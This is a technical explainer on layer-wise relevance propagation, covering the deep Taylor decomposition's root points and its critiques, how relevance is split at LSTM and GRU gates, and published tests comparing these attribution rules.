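| Toward zero, twice as fast for positive weights | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.33 | −0.33 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
| Lower only the inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 | z+ |
| Shortest distance to the line | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 | w² |
| Raise only x₂ | (1, 4) | 0 | 1 | no standard rule |

The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so the shares are the same for every input that activates the neuron. The expansion in the last row is equally exact, because raising x₂ to 4 also switches the neuron off. Any two scores that add up to 1 correspond to some point on the line.

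Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice of root point by requiring it to be a possible input to the layer. After a ReLU, this excludes points with negative coordinates. But the requirement does not determine a unique split here, even if the scores must also be non-negative, because every split between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a root point with non-negative coordinates.

The derivation does explain why Montavon and colleagues, in their tutorial, advise training networks with biases forced to be zero or negative. The search for the z+ rule lowers the positively weighted inputs toward zero. Once they reach zero, only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so if the bias is zero or negative, the search must have reached a root. With a positive bias, there may be no root on the path. In the earlier example with a bias of 3, the neuron is still active when both inputs are zero, and continuing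 along the same line leads to a root where both inputs are negative. Expanding there gives the same scores as leaving the bias out of the denominator, but the preceding ReLU could never produce that point.

### Repeating the expansion layer by layer

Below the top layer, the quantity to expand is the relevance of a neuron, regarded as a function of the activations in the layer beneath it. This function can be complicated, because a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it. Deep Taylor decomposition simplifies it with an assumption:

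Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ is positive and constant

If that holds, the relevance is itself the output of a ReLU neuron, with weights wⱼₖcₖ and bias bₖcₖ:

Rₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖcₖ + bₖcₖ)

We can then choose a root point exactly as before. The factor cₖ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the rule and cancels, so the rules for a single neuron apply unchanged. The next layer down needs the same assumption. Under the z+ rule, the relevance of neuron j is aⱼcⱼ, with

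cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · (aₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) · cₖ

This factor is never negative, but it depends on the activations. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is approximately constant, because aⱼ affects it only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect. Researchers have since extended the derivation to the gates of an LSTM and to walks through a graph network.

The two-input network, whose output is h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), shows how the assumption can fail. At (1, 2), the z+ rule assigns the whole output of 2 to h₁, whose activation is 3, so its factor is 2/3. If x₁ rises to 2, the hidden activations become 4 and 3, the output falls to 1, and the factor drops to 1/4. With a constant factor, the relevance of h₁ would have risen to 2.67, but it fell to 1. This is a hard case for the argument because two hidden neurons offer little dilution. The factors may vary less in a wide layer, but the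 derivation does not limit how much they vary.

### The objections of Sixt and Landgraf

Some users of LRP cite the theory as a reason to trust its scores. Holzinger and colleagues, for example, wrote in a 2022 overview that LRP has a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examined the theory and concluded that it cannot support such claims.

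A point where a ReLU network's output is zero is not necessarily a valid root point for the Taylor expansion. The network divides its input space into regions, and the output is linear within each one, so a first-order expansion is exact inside a region but can be badly wrong across its border. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) equals 1 at x = 1. Expanding at the root x = 0.5, on the border of the active region, gives a relevance of 2·(1 − 0.5) = 1, which matches the output. The output is also zero at x = 0, but the slope there is zero too, so expanding at that point gives a relevance of zero.

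This requirement still applies when the problem is divided into layers. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the valid region for a layer's root points is never larger than the region in which the rest of the network is linear. In the worst case, the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, so the valid region around an input can be tiny. But root points are chosen one neuron at a time, with no constraint to keep them inside that region.

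Suppose, nevertheless, that every root point is valid. If the root points also stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient × input. The relevance passed to a neuron is a slope times a − ã, where ã is its value at the root point. Within a region the slope is constant, and if ã is constant as well, differentiating the relevance just returns the slope. Multiplying these slopes through the layers is the chain rule, so the final scores are

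Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The formula no longer contains the root points of the upper layers. With x̃ at the origin, the scores equal gradient × input. Fixed root points would be convenient, since one search per region would be enough, but they make the scores depend on the unstable gradient again.

The alternative is to let the root points move with the input, as they do under the z+ rule. The derivative of a − ã then also depends on how ã changes, which the theory does not restrict. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

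This happens, for example, in a network that only adds its inputs, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and output h₁ + h₂. At (1, 1) the output is 2, and the natural scores are 1 and 1. For the top layer, we choose the root point (h₂ − h₁, h₁ − h₂), whose coordinates always add up to zero. At this input the root point is the origin, and each hidden neuron receives a relevance of 1. As functions of h₁ and h₂, these relevances are 2h₁ − h₂ and 2h₂ − h₁. Expanding the first at (0, 0) gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2 and −1. Expanding the second at (2, 1), where it is also zero, gives them 1 and 0. The total scores are therefore 3 and −1. They add up to 2, and each root point satisfies the condition on linear regions, but x₂ gets a negative score even though it helped to raise the output.

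No one uses such root points in practice. The chosen propagation rule fully determines the scores, and the standard derivation treats cₖ as constant to avoid differentiating moving root points. The objection is that the theory does not justify choosing one rule over another, because it would support competing rules equally well.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus would remove the borders between regions. But the slope would then vary from point to point, so differentiating the relevance would produce second derivatives. Each further layer raises the order by one, so a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n, whose behavior is unclear. Sixt and Landgraf note that these terms do not vanish in LSTMs either. The derivation for ReLU networks therefore does not simply carry over to a recurrent network with tanh signals and sigmoid gates.

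### How often the root points were invalid

To check whether the standard rules satisfy the condition on regions, Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points instead of relying on the finished formulas. They used a network with three layers of ten ReLU neurons, random weights and no positive biases, and drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1. Their relevance scores matched those of Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods, to within 0.00000001.

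If a root point lies in the same linear region as the original input, the network's gradient must be equal at both points. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, the gradients were equal for only 38.70% of the root points tested, while the theory requires 100%. LRP-0, the z+ rule and the w² rule also fell short of 100%. The share of root points in the same region as the input could be even lower, because separate regions can have the same gradient.

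They also found that 13.85% of the LRP-γ root points left the network's output unchanged. A root point is supposed to remove what the network detected, so these points cannot explain the output. But some of these points may be harmless. In the published pseudocode, a neuron with no relevance to pass on has its root point at the input itself, where the output is necessarily the same. If the count includes such neurons, they also raise the 38.70% figure.

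The network was small and untrained, so these percentages do not estimate how often the problem occurs in trained models. Sixt and Landgraf wanted a counterexample, and one network is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points. They expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks because the regions there are smaller, but they did not measure this.

### The case for the theory as a design guide

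Montavon and colleagues give the theory a more modest role in their tutorial. They recommend using the rules derived from it by default and replacing them if the heatmaps are unsatisfactory and other rules do better in a test. On this view, a rule can be useful without a flawless derivation, and the expansion helps by suggesting rules that people might not otherwise try.

Their rule for pixels is a good example. Under LRP-0, a black pixel with value 0 always receives zero relevance, because its contribution is zero. But darkness can be evidence. If pixel values range from l to h, searching for a root within that range leads to shares proportional to

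xᵢwᵢ − l·wᵢ⁺ − h·wᵢ⁻

where wᵢ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. For a black pixel with a weight of −2 and a range from 0 to 1, this gives 2. The pixel receives positive relevance because a bright pixel in its place would have weakened the neuron.

The derived rules can also be more stable than the gradient. Montavon and colleagues build the function max(x₁, x₂) by adding half of each of three hidden ReLUs, which compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂. Gradient × input gives scores of 2.01 and 0 at (2.01, 2), but 0 and 2.01 at the nearby point (2, 2.01). The z+ rule gives 1.01 and 1 at the first point and 1 and 1.01 at the second, which are also the function's Shapley values, measured from zero. Montavon and colleagues also tested a trained digit classifier by moving a handwritten 2 across the image. The output varied little and the deep Taylor scores changed fairly smoothly,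 but the gradient-based scores fluctuated strongly.

They propose choosing among rules by pixel-flipping, a deletion test that removes the most relevant features first and records how quickly the output falls. As an illustration, they blackened four-by-four-pixel patches of a digit image, and the output fell faster with deep Taylor scores than with sensitivity or gradient × input. They caution that the result depends partly on how one removes the features.

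This is a reasonable defense of the rules, but it means that the evidence for them has to come from the tests. Someone who selects a rule because it does well at pixel-flipping also needs a different test to confirm that the explanations are good. Some of the same researchers later moved further from derivation and advised users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him", although an explanation can be easy to understand and still misrepresent the network. Sixt and Landgraf cite this advice as a sign that the choice rests with the user.

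### What the derivation guarantees

For a single ReLU neuron, the expansion is exact at any root point on the border of its active region. For a whole ReLU network without biases, gradient × input is also exact. Applying the z+ rule through many layers is not guaranteed to be exact, because it depends on the assumption that cₖ is constant. If the output is positive and no bias is positive, the z+ scores add up to the output and are never negative, but this follows from the rule's arithmetic and doesn't depend on the Taylor expansion.

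The theory also doesn't single out one correct set of scores. Sixt and Landgraf contrast it with the Shapley value, the only division that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. Deep Taylor scores can differ even between two networks that compute the same function. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) also computes max(x₁, x₂). At (10, 2), the z+ rule gives scores of 8 and 2 for this network, but 9 and 1 for the one with three hidden ReLUs.

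In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf examined how explanations depend on the later layers and found that scores can be positive and add up to the output but still be insensitive to much of the network.

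## How an LSTM's relevance is divided at its gates

Researchers have used four rules to divide relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies in an LSTM, and the same word can get very different scores depending on the rule.

### One step of an LSTM

At step t, the network takes in a vector xₜ, such as the numbers that represent a word, along with its own output yₜ₋₁ from the previous step. It then computes:

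zₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U yₜ₋₁ + b) (cell input)

iₜ = σ(Wⁱ xₜ + Uⁱ yₜ₋₁ + bⁱ) (input gate)

fₜ = σ(Wᶠ xₜ + Uᶠ yₜ₋₁ + bᶠ) (forget gate)

oₜ = σ(Wᵒ xₜ + Uᵒ yₜ₋₁ + bᵒ) (output gate)

cₜ = iₜ·zₜ + fₜ·cₜ₋₁ (cell state)

yₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ) (cell output)

W and U are weights, b is a bias, and σ is the sigmoid. From here on, z with a time index means the cell input, not the weighted sum it meant in earlier formulas. The network often has dozens or hundreds of memory cells, each with its own three gates. Cells affect one another only through the weighted sums, which include the previous outputs of all the cells.

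The cell state is the LSTM's memory. The cell input is new content, with a value between −1 and 1, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the memory. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory remains, and the output gate sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. If the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the memory passes through the step almost unchanged. The initial cell state c₀ and the initial output y₀ are both zero. After the last step, n, a classifier computes its scores as weighted sums of the final outputs yₙ.

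For a sentence of 20 words, the unrolled network consists of 20 copies of these equations, which share their weights but have different activations. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues reduce the computation to three operations:

- linear maps, the weighted sums inside tanh and σ
- gated products, in which a gate multiplies a signal
- accumulation, which adds the new content to what remains of the old memory

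LRP-ε handles the linear maps and the addition, and relevance passes unchanged through tanh. The remaining operations are the products iₜ·zₜ, fₜ·cₜ₋₁ and oₜ·tanh(cₜ), where the first factor is the gate and the second is the signal.

### Four rules for a product

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed the signal-take-all rule, which gives the signal all of the product's relevance. In the same year, Ding and colleagues, working on machine translation, divided the relevance in proportion to the two factors. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered both an equal split and a proportional one in *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning with delayed rewards. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues compare the rules and add a version of the proportional rule with absolute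 values.

For a gate g, a signal s and a product with relevance R, the rules are:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all (LRP-all) | 0 | R |
| Proportional (LRP-prop) | g / (g + s) · R | s / (g + s) · R |
| Absolute-value (LRP-abs) | abs(g) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) · R | abs(s) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) · R |
| Equal split (LRP-half) | R / 2 | R / 2 |

All four conserve relevance. In tests on standard LSTMs, signal-take-all did much better than the others.

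The proportional rule divides a product as if it were a sum. *RUDDER* derives it from a Taylor expansion of x₁x₂ around a point (a, a), which gives terms of a(x₁ − a) and a(x₂ − a). As a approaches zero, the ratio of these terms approaches x₁ to x₂, but both terms also approach zero. With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a = 0.01, they add up to about 0.05, although the product is 6. The rule therefore takes its proportions from an approximation that accounts for almost none of the product.

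The derivation also assumes that both factors are positive, but an LSTM's signals can be negative. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.5, the denominator is zero. *RUDDER* avoids this by first rescaling both factors to the range 0 to 1, but the formula in the table does not include this step. When Arras and colleagues tested that formula on a sentiment classifier, they needed a stabilizer of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

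Two papers by Arras and colleagues use the same symbols in the proportional rule for different quantities. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* writes the product as z_g·z_s, so the symbols stand for the factors themselves, as g and s do in the table. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* writes it as σ(z_g)·tanh(z_s), so the symbols stand for pre-activations, the weighted sums before σ and tanh. The formula for the shares looks the same in both papers but gives different results. If the gate's pre-activation is 0 and the signal's is 1, the factors are 0.5 and 0.76. The gate then receives 40% of the relevance if we use the factors, and none if we use the pre-activations.

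This difference matters when reusing the rules. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) applies LRP to a brain-scan network that computes attention weights by multiplying a tanh signal by a sigmoid gate. The paper rejects signal-take-all because both factors contribute to the weight. It also rejects the absolute-value rule, which it interprets as using pre-activations, because pre-activations have no fixed scale. The new rule it proposes uses the two factors instead, but is identical to the absolute-value rule in the table.

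### Why the gate might deserve nothing

The main argument for signal-take-all is that, as Arras and colleagues point out, the LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. On this view, credit for the memory's content should go to the word that supplied it rather than to the gate that let it through.

Although the gate receives no relevance, its value has already affected how much relevance the product receives from the layer above, as Arras and colleagues explained when they introduced the rule. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, and the cell adds the product, 0.4, to an old memory of 0.4. The product then receives half of the cell's relevance, and all of that half goes to the signal. If the gate had been 0.25, the product would have been 0.2 and received only a third.

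Other descriptions of the rule lead to the same scores. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) treats each gate as a weight that changes from step to step. The product is then an ordinary weighted contribution, so LRP-ε applies without an additional rule. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) treats the output gate as part of an activation function, oₜ·tanh(·), through which relevance passes unchanged.

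Signal-take-all is also easy to compute with automatic differentiation. If the software treats the gate as a constant, the derivative of the product with respect to the signal is g. Multiplying by s gives the whole product, so the signal receives all the relevance.

Without detaching anything, gradient × input would give the full relevance to both factors. *MambaLRP* (2024) describes this doubling in Mamba, a newer kind of sequence model that also multiplies its signals by gates. The remedy there is to rewrite the product as half itself and half a constant of the same value:

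p = 0.5·g·s + 0.5·[g·s]

The brackets again mark a detached number. Each factor now receives half of the relevance, which is the equal split. The paper mentions detaching one of the two factors as an alternative.

Both rules are also used for Transformers, which multiply signals by attention weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, the first extension of LRP to Transformers treats these weights as constants, which amounts to signal-take-all. A later method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between signal and weight, so that some can reach the parts of the network that compute the attention weights.

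### Deriving the rule from a root point

Arras and colleagues also derive signal-take-all from deep Taylor decomposition. Let v be the gate's pre-activation and u the signal's. As in the derivation for ReLU layers, they assume that the product's relevance equals its value times a constant c:

R(v, u) = σ(v)·tanh(u)·c

A root point must make this zero. The sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the root must have u = 0. The nearest such point is (v, 0), which leaves the gate unchanged and removes the signal. The first-order terms of the expansion there are:

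gate: σ′(v)·tanh(0)·c·(v − v) = 0

signal: σ(v)·tanh′(0)·c·(u − 0) = σ(v)·u·c

The gate's term is zero because its pre-activation is unchanged at the root point and because tanh(0) is zero. The second reason applies at every other root point too, so the gate would receive no relevance there either.

The signal's term is approximate. It contains u where the actual relevance contains tanh(u), because the expansion replaces tanh with its tangent at zero, which keeps rising while tanh levels off. For u = 0.5 the term is 8% too large, and for u = 2 it is more than twice the actual relevance. Signal-take-all avoids this error by giving the signal exactly the relevance that arrived. The expansion would be exact if the signal's activation function were the identity or a ReLU.

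The result depends on expanding in the pre-activations. If we expand the product g·s in g and s instead, setting the gate to zero also gives a root. For a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8, this is the nearest root, so the gate would receive all the relevance. The derivation supports signal-take-all for a standard LSTM partly because tanh can reach zero and a sigmoid cannot. Arras and colleagues note that a cell with sigmoids for both gate and signal calls for a different rule. The derivation also assumes that c is constant, which is as open to question here as it was for ReLU networks.

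### The backward pass through one step

With signal-take-all, relevance flows back from the score as follows.

1. LRP-ε divides the score of the chosen class among the final outputs yₙ and the bias of the output layer.
2. At the output gate, each cell's relevance goes entirely to tanh(cₜ) and on to the cell state cₜ.
3. The cell state divides its relevance between its two terms in proportion to their values. The new content receives (iₜzₜ / cₜ)·R(cₜ), and the old memory receives (fₜcₜ₋₁ / cₜ)·R(cₜ).
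4. The input gate and forget gate keep nothing, so these amounts go to zₜ and cₜ₋₁.
5. The relevance of zₜ passes through tanh, and LRP-ε divides it among the numbers in xₜ, the previous outputs yₜ₋₁ and the bias b. Adding up the relevance of the numbers in xₜ gives the score of the word at step t.
6. The relevance of yₜ₋₁ passes through the previous step's output gate to cₜ₋₁, where it joins the relevance from the forget-gate product. The process then repeats from point 3 for step t − 1.

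As Hao points out, relevance therefore reaches the earlier memory by two paths:

R(cₜ₋₁) = (fₜcₜ₋₁ / cₜ)·R(cₜ) + R(yₜ₋₁)

The first path carries what the cell retained, and the second carries what it passed to other cells, or back to its own input, at the next step.

Biases absorb some of the relevance, but only those of the cell inputs and the output layer, since no relevance enters the gates. Each cell's input bias can absorb relevance at every step, up to 20 times in a 20-word sentence. Arras and colleagues also tried spreading this share evenly over the lower neurons, but by default they leave it in the biases.

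Bypassing the gates also avoids the sigmoid's problem with inputs near zero. Under signal-take-all, relevance passes only through tanh, whose ratio of output to input is never more than 1.

### Relevance fades as the memory does

To see how relevance reaches distant steps, we can follow the memory of a single cell. Arras and colleagues simplify the analysis by assuming that the cell input depends only on the current word, which removes the path through yₜ₋₁. Let r be the relevance of the final cell state divided by its value, so that R(cₙ) = r·cₙ, and leave out the stabilizer. The cell state in the denominator then cancels at each step:

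R(zₙ) = r · iₙzₙ

R(zₙ₋₁) = r · fₙ · iₙ₋₁zₙ₋₁

R(zₙ₋₂) = r · fₙ · fₙ₋₁ · iₙ₋₂zₙ₋₂

Each step further back multiplies the relevance by one more forget gate value. If every forget gate is 0.9, the factor for content from 50 steps back is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With gates of 0.99 it is about 61%, and with gates of 0.5 it falls below 0.1% after ten steps.

This fading need not be an error, because the memory fades in the same way. Expanding the equation for the cell state gives:

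cₙ = iₙzₙ + fₙ·iₙ₋₁zₙ₋₁ + fₙ·fₙ₋₁·iₙ₋₂zₙ₋₂ + …

Each step's relevance is r times the corresponding term, so it is proportional to what remains of that step's content at the end. If only 0.5% remains, the word's score excludes the other 99.5% because the network has already discarded it.

In a full LSTM, an early word may still receive substantial relevance, because its content can move to another cell through yₜ₋₁ before the first cell loses it. But if the word's lasting effect was to set a gate, signal-take-all assigns it no relevance for that effect.

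*RUDDER* uses LRP to find which earlier actions led to a reward at the end of a game, so relevance must reach distant steps. To prevent forgetting from reducing that relevance, the paper fixes every forget gate at 1. Step t then receives a fraction iₜzₜ / cₙ of the final relevance, however long ago it occurred. This changes the network as well as the explanation, because the cell can no longer discard anything.

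### A cell with two steps

Suppose a cell has these values:

- step 1: i₁ = 1 and z₁ = 0.8, so c₁ = 0.8
- step 2: f₂ = 0.5, i₂ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.2

The final cell state is c₂ = 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·(−0.2) = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. We take this as the score to explain, so c₂ has a relevance of 0.3.

The accumulation step assigns 0.4 to the product f₂c₁ and −0.1 to the product i₂z₂. Under signal-take-all, the 0.4 goes to c₁ and then to z₁, and the −0.1 goes to z₂. The signs of the scores indicate that the first input raised the final state and the second lowered it.

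The equal split starts from the same 0.4 and −0.1. Half of the 0.4 goes to the forget gate, leaving 0.2 for c₁. Half of that 0.2 goes to the first input gate, leaving 0.1 for z₁. The −0.1 is also halved, so each factor of the second product receives −0.05.

| Rule | z₁ | z₂ | i₁ | f₂ | i₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Equal split | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
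| Proportional | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.17 | 0.30 |
| Absolute-value | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

The proportional rule gives z₂ positive relevance even though z₂ lowered the cell state, because the second product has a relevance of −0.1 and z₂ receives −0.2/0.3 of it. Gradient × input gives the signals the same relevance as signal-take-all does, but it also gives each gate the full relevance of its product, so the total relevance is more than three times the score.

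If we hold the gates fixed, the cell state is linear in the signals. Setting z₁ to zero then lowers the cell state by 0.4, and setting z₂ to zero raises it by 0.1, which matches the signal-take-all scores. In a real network, though, removing a word would usually change the gates too.

The equal split gives z₁ a quarter of the relevance it gets under signal-take-all, because the relevance passes through two products, each of which halves it. This reduction doesn't depend on how much the cell forgot. Suppose a cell carries a value unchanged through ten steps, with every forget gate at 1 and no new content. Signal-take-all assigns all of the relevance to the original value, while the equal split assigns it 1/1,024 and the rest to the ten forget gates.

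LRP then has to redistribute each gate's share to the words and earlier outputs that set the gate. This is difficult even in the small example, where f₂ and i₂ are both 0.5. A sigmoid equals 0.5 only when its input is zero, so the contributions to each gate cancel exactly, and LRP-0 would have to divide by zero. If the contributions to f₂ were 1 and −1, LRP-ε with ε = 0.001 would turn the gate's relevance of 0.2 into scores of 200 and −200. These scores add up to zero, so the stabilizer would absorb the original 0.2.

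Cell decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs, gives scores close to those of signal-take-all. Poerner and colleagues credit it to Murdoch and Szlam. It calculates how much of the memory at each step would survive the later forget gates, applies the final tanh and output gate, and scores each word by the change from one step to the next. For our cell with an output gate of 1, the results are tanh(0.4) = 0.38 after the first step and tanh(0.3) = 0.29 after the second, so the scores are 0.38 and −0.09. Signal-take-all, starting from the same output of 0.29, gives 0.39 and −0.10.

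### GRUs and bidirectional networks

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state. In the form that Poerner and colleagues use, it computes

zₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U(rₜ·yₜ₋₁) + b)

yₜ = uₜ·yₜ₋₁ + (1 − uₜ)·zₜ

The update gate uₜ balances the old state against the new content, and the reset gate rₜ controls how much of the old state is used to calculate the new content. Signal-take-all treats uₜ, 1 − uₜ and rₜ as weights. If the old state is 0.6, the new content is −0.4 and the update gate is 0.75, the new state is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. If the new state's relevance is also 0.35, the rule assigns 0.45 to the old state and −0.1 to the new content. The new content then passes some of its relevance back to the old state through the reset gate, so here too the old state receives relevance by two paths.

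Some papers define the update gate the other way around. In *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026), the gate multiplies the new content, and one minus the gate multiplies the old state. Applying relevance formulas written for one definition to the other would swap the shares given to the old state and the new content. The paper applies signal-take-all to GRUs that store the history of each node in a changing graph, and describes the rule as widely adopted.

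A bidirectional LSTM consists of two LSTMs, one reading the sentence forward and the other backward. The output layer takes the final outputs of both, so LRP-ε divides the output score between them at that layer. LRP then propagates each share back through its own LSTM, and a word's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the two. The forward LSTM reads the first word of the sentence first, while the backward LSTM reads it last, so forgetting affects opposite ends of the sentence in the two LSTMs.

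If forgetting alone determined the scores, we would expect the two ends of a sentence to receive similar amounts of relevance. Arras and colleagues examined where relevance fell in 1,104 movie-review sentences of at least 19 words, using absolute values so that positive and negative scores would not cancel. For the class "neutral", relevance was distributed nearly symmetrically and fell mostly on the words that each LSTM read last. For the four other classes, from "very negative" to "very positive", most of it fell in the second half of the sentence. They suggest that this is because reviewers tend to introduce the film first and give their verdict at the end.

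## Tests of LSTM explanations

Nobody knows how much relevance each word of a movie review should receive, so a plausible heatmap is weak evidence for a propagation rule. Arras and colleagues therefore compared the four gate rules on simple arithmetic, where the task determines the correct scores. They then checked whether the highest-scoring words in movie reviews mattered to the prediction. The comparison also included gradient × input, occlusion and contextual decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs.

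### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition to score phrases as well as single words. For a chosen word or phrase, the method splits every cell state and cell output into β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which contains everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the rest of the sentence. Multiplying the final β by a class's output weights gives the phrase's score for that class.

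The method first divides the value of each tanh or sigmoid among the terms inside it. It averages each term's effect over the possible orders of adding them, much as the Shapley value does. For example, tanh(2 − 1) is 0.76. The term 2 contributes 0.96 if it is added first and 1.52 if it is added second, for an average of 1.24. The term −1 gets −0.48. Each gate and signal is then a sum of contributions. The method multiplies these sums out and sorts the resulting terms into β and γ.

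Suppose a word supplies a signal of 0.8 and the input gate is 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from the gate's bias and 0.2 from an earlier word. Their product is 0.56. Contextual decomposition assigns 0.5·0.8 = 0.40 to the word and puts the other 0.16 in γ, because it depends on both words. It also leaves the 0.16 in γ when scoring the earlier word, so neither word gets it. Signal-take-all assigns all 0.56 to the word that supplied the signal.

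Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with four other methods on a review containing "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. On movie reviews, its word scores correlated at 0.76 with a linear model's coefficients, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. But Arras and colleagues object that agreement with a linear model is a poor test, because the linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on contextual decomposition, notes that the decomposition is only approximate because the contributions interact nonlinearly.

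### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In the arithmetic test, each input is a sequence of pairs. Most pairs have a zero in the first place and a random distractor number in the second. Two pairs, at random positions, have their number in the first place instead. The network must add these two numbers, or subtract the later one from the earlier one. For the sequence (0, 0.6), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.8), (0.7, 0), the sum is 1.6 and the difference is 0.2.

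An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can learn either task. Arras and colleagues collected 50 such networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached that accuracy. The researchers explained each network's output on 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 pairs.

In a correct explanation of addition, the relevance of each of the two numbers increases linearly with its value, so relevance and value have a correlation of 100%. In subtraction, the correlation for the later number should be −100%. The table also gives the share of total absolute relevance assigned to the two numbers, which would be about 15% if relevance were spread evenly over the sequence.

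| Method | Addition: earlier number | Later number | Share | Subtraction: earlier number | Later number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
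| Equal split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute-value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Subtraction is harder than addition because the order of the numbers matters. The cell can add numbers by accumulating them, but when it subtracts, 0.7 must raise the output if it comes first and lower it if it comes second, so the network has to remember whether a number has already arrived. According to Arras and colleagues, it uses its gates to do this.

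They suspect that occlusion fails because the network was always given two relevant numbers during training and responds unpredictably when one is missing. Occluding a distractor also creates an unfamiliar input, the pair (0, 0), which may be why occlusion assigned three quarters of its relevance to the distractors.

They suspect that saturated gates, whose values are close to 0 or 1, cause problems for contextual decomposition, because dividing a sigmoid into separate contributions becomes inaccurate at those values. The method's treatment of interactions may also contribute. The later number counts as negative only because the earlier one came first, and contextual decomposition assigns such joint effects to neither number.

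The other three product rules fail even at addition. They pass relevance into the gates, and every gate takes the current pair as input, so relevance can reach the distractors. The equal split also halves the relevance at each forget gate, which could explain why that rule's scores follow the later number more closely than the earlier one.

Gradient × input does about as well as signal-take-all, but the test suits gradient × input because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers. If the network has learned that function well, gradient × input gives the right scores.

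In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that signal-take-all gives worse results when the LSTM has more memory cells. This suggests that larger networks also store the numbers in their gates, where the rule assigns no relevance. The same can happen in addition problems where all the numbers are positive. The researchers therefore treat the test as a minimum requirement. A method that fails with one memory cell is probably a poor choice in general, but one that passes may still fail on a larger network.

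### Deleting words from movie reviews

For a more realistic test, Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that sorts movie-review sentences into five sentiment classes. It chose the correct class for 46.3% of full sentences. For the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, they calculated each word's relevance for the true class.

When the network had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the one, two or three words with the highest relevance, which should lower accuracy. When it had classified the sentence incorrectly, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance, which should raise accuracy by removing evidence against the true class. The table averages the changes over one, two and three deletions, on a scale where random deletion is 0 and probability-based occlusion is 100.

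| Method | Highest relevance first | Lowest relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| Equal split | −3 | 3 |

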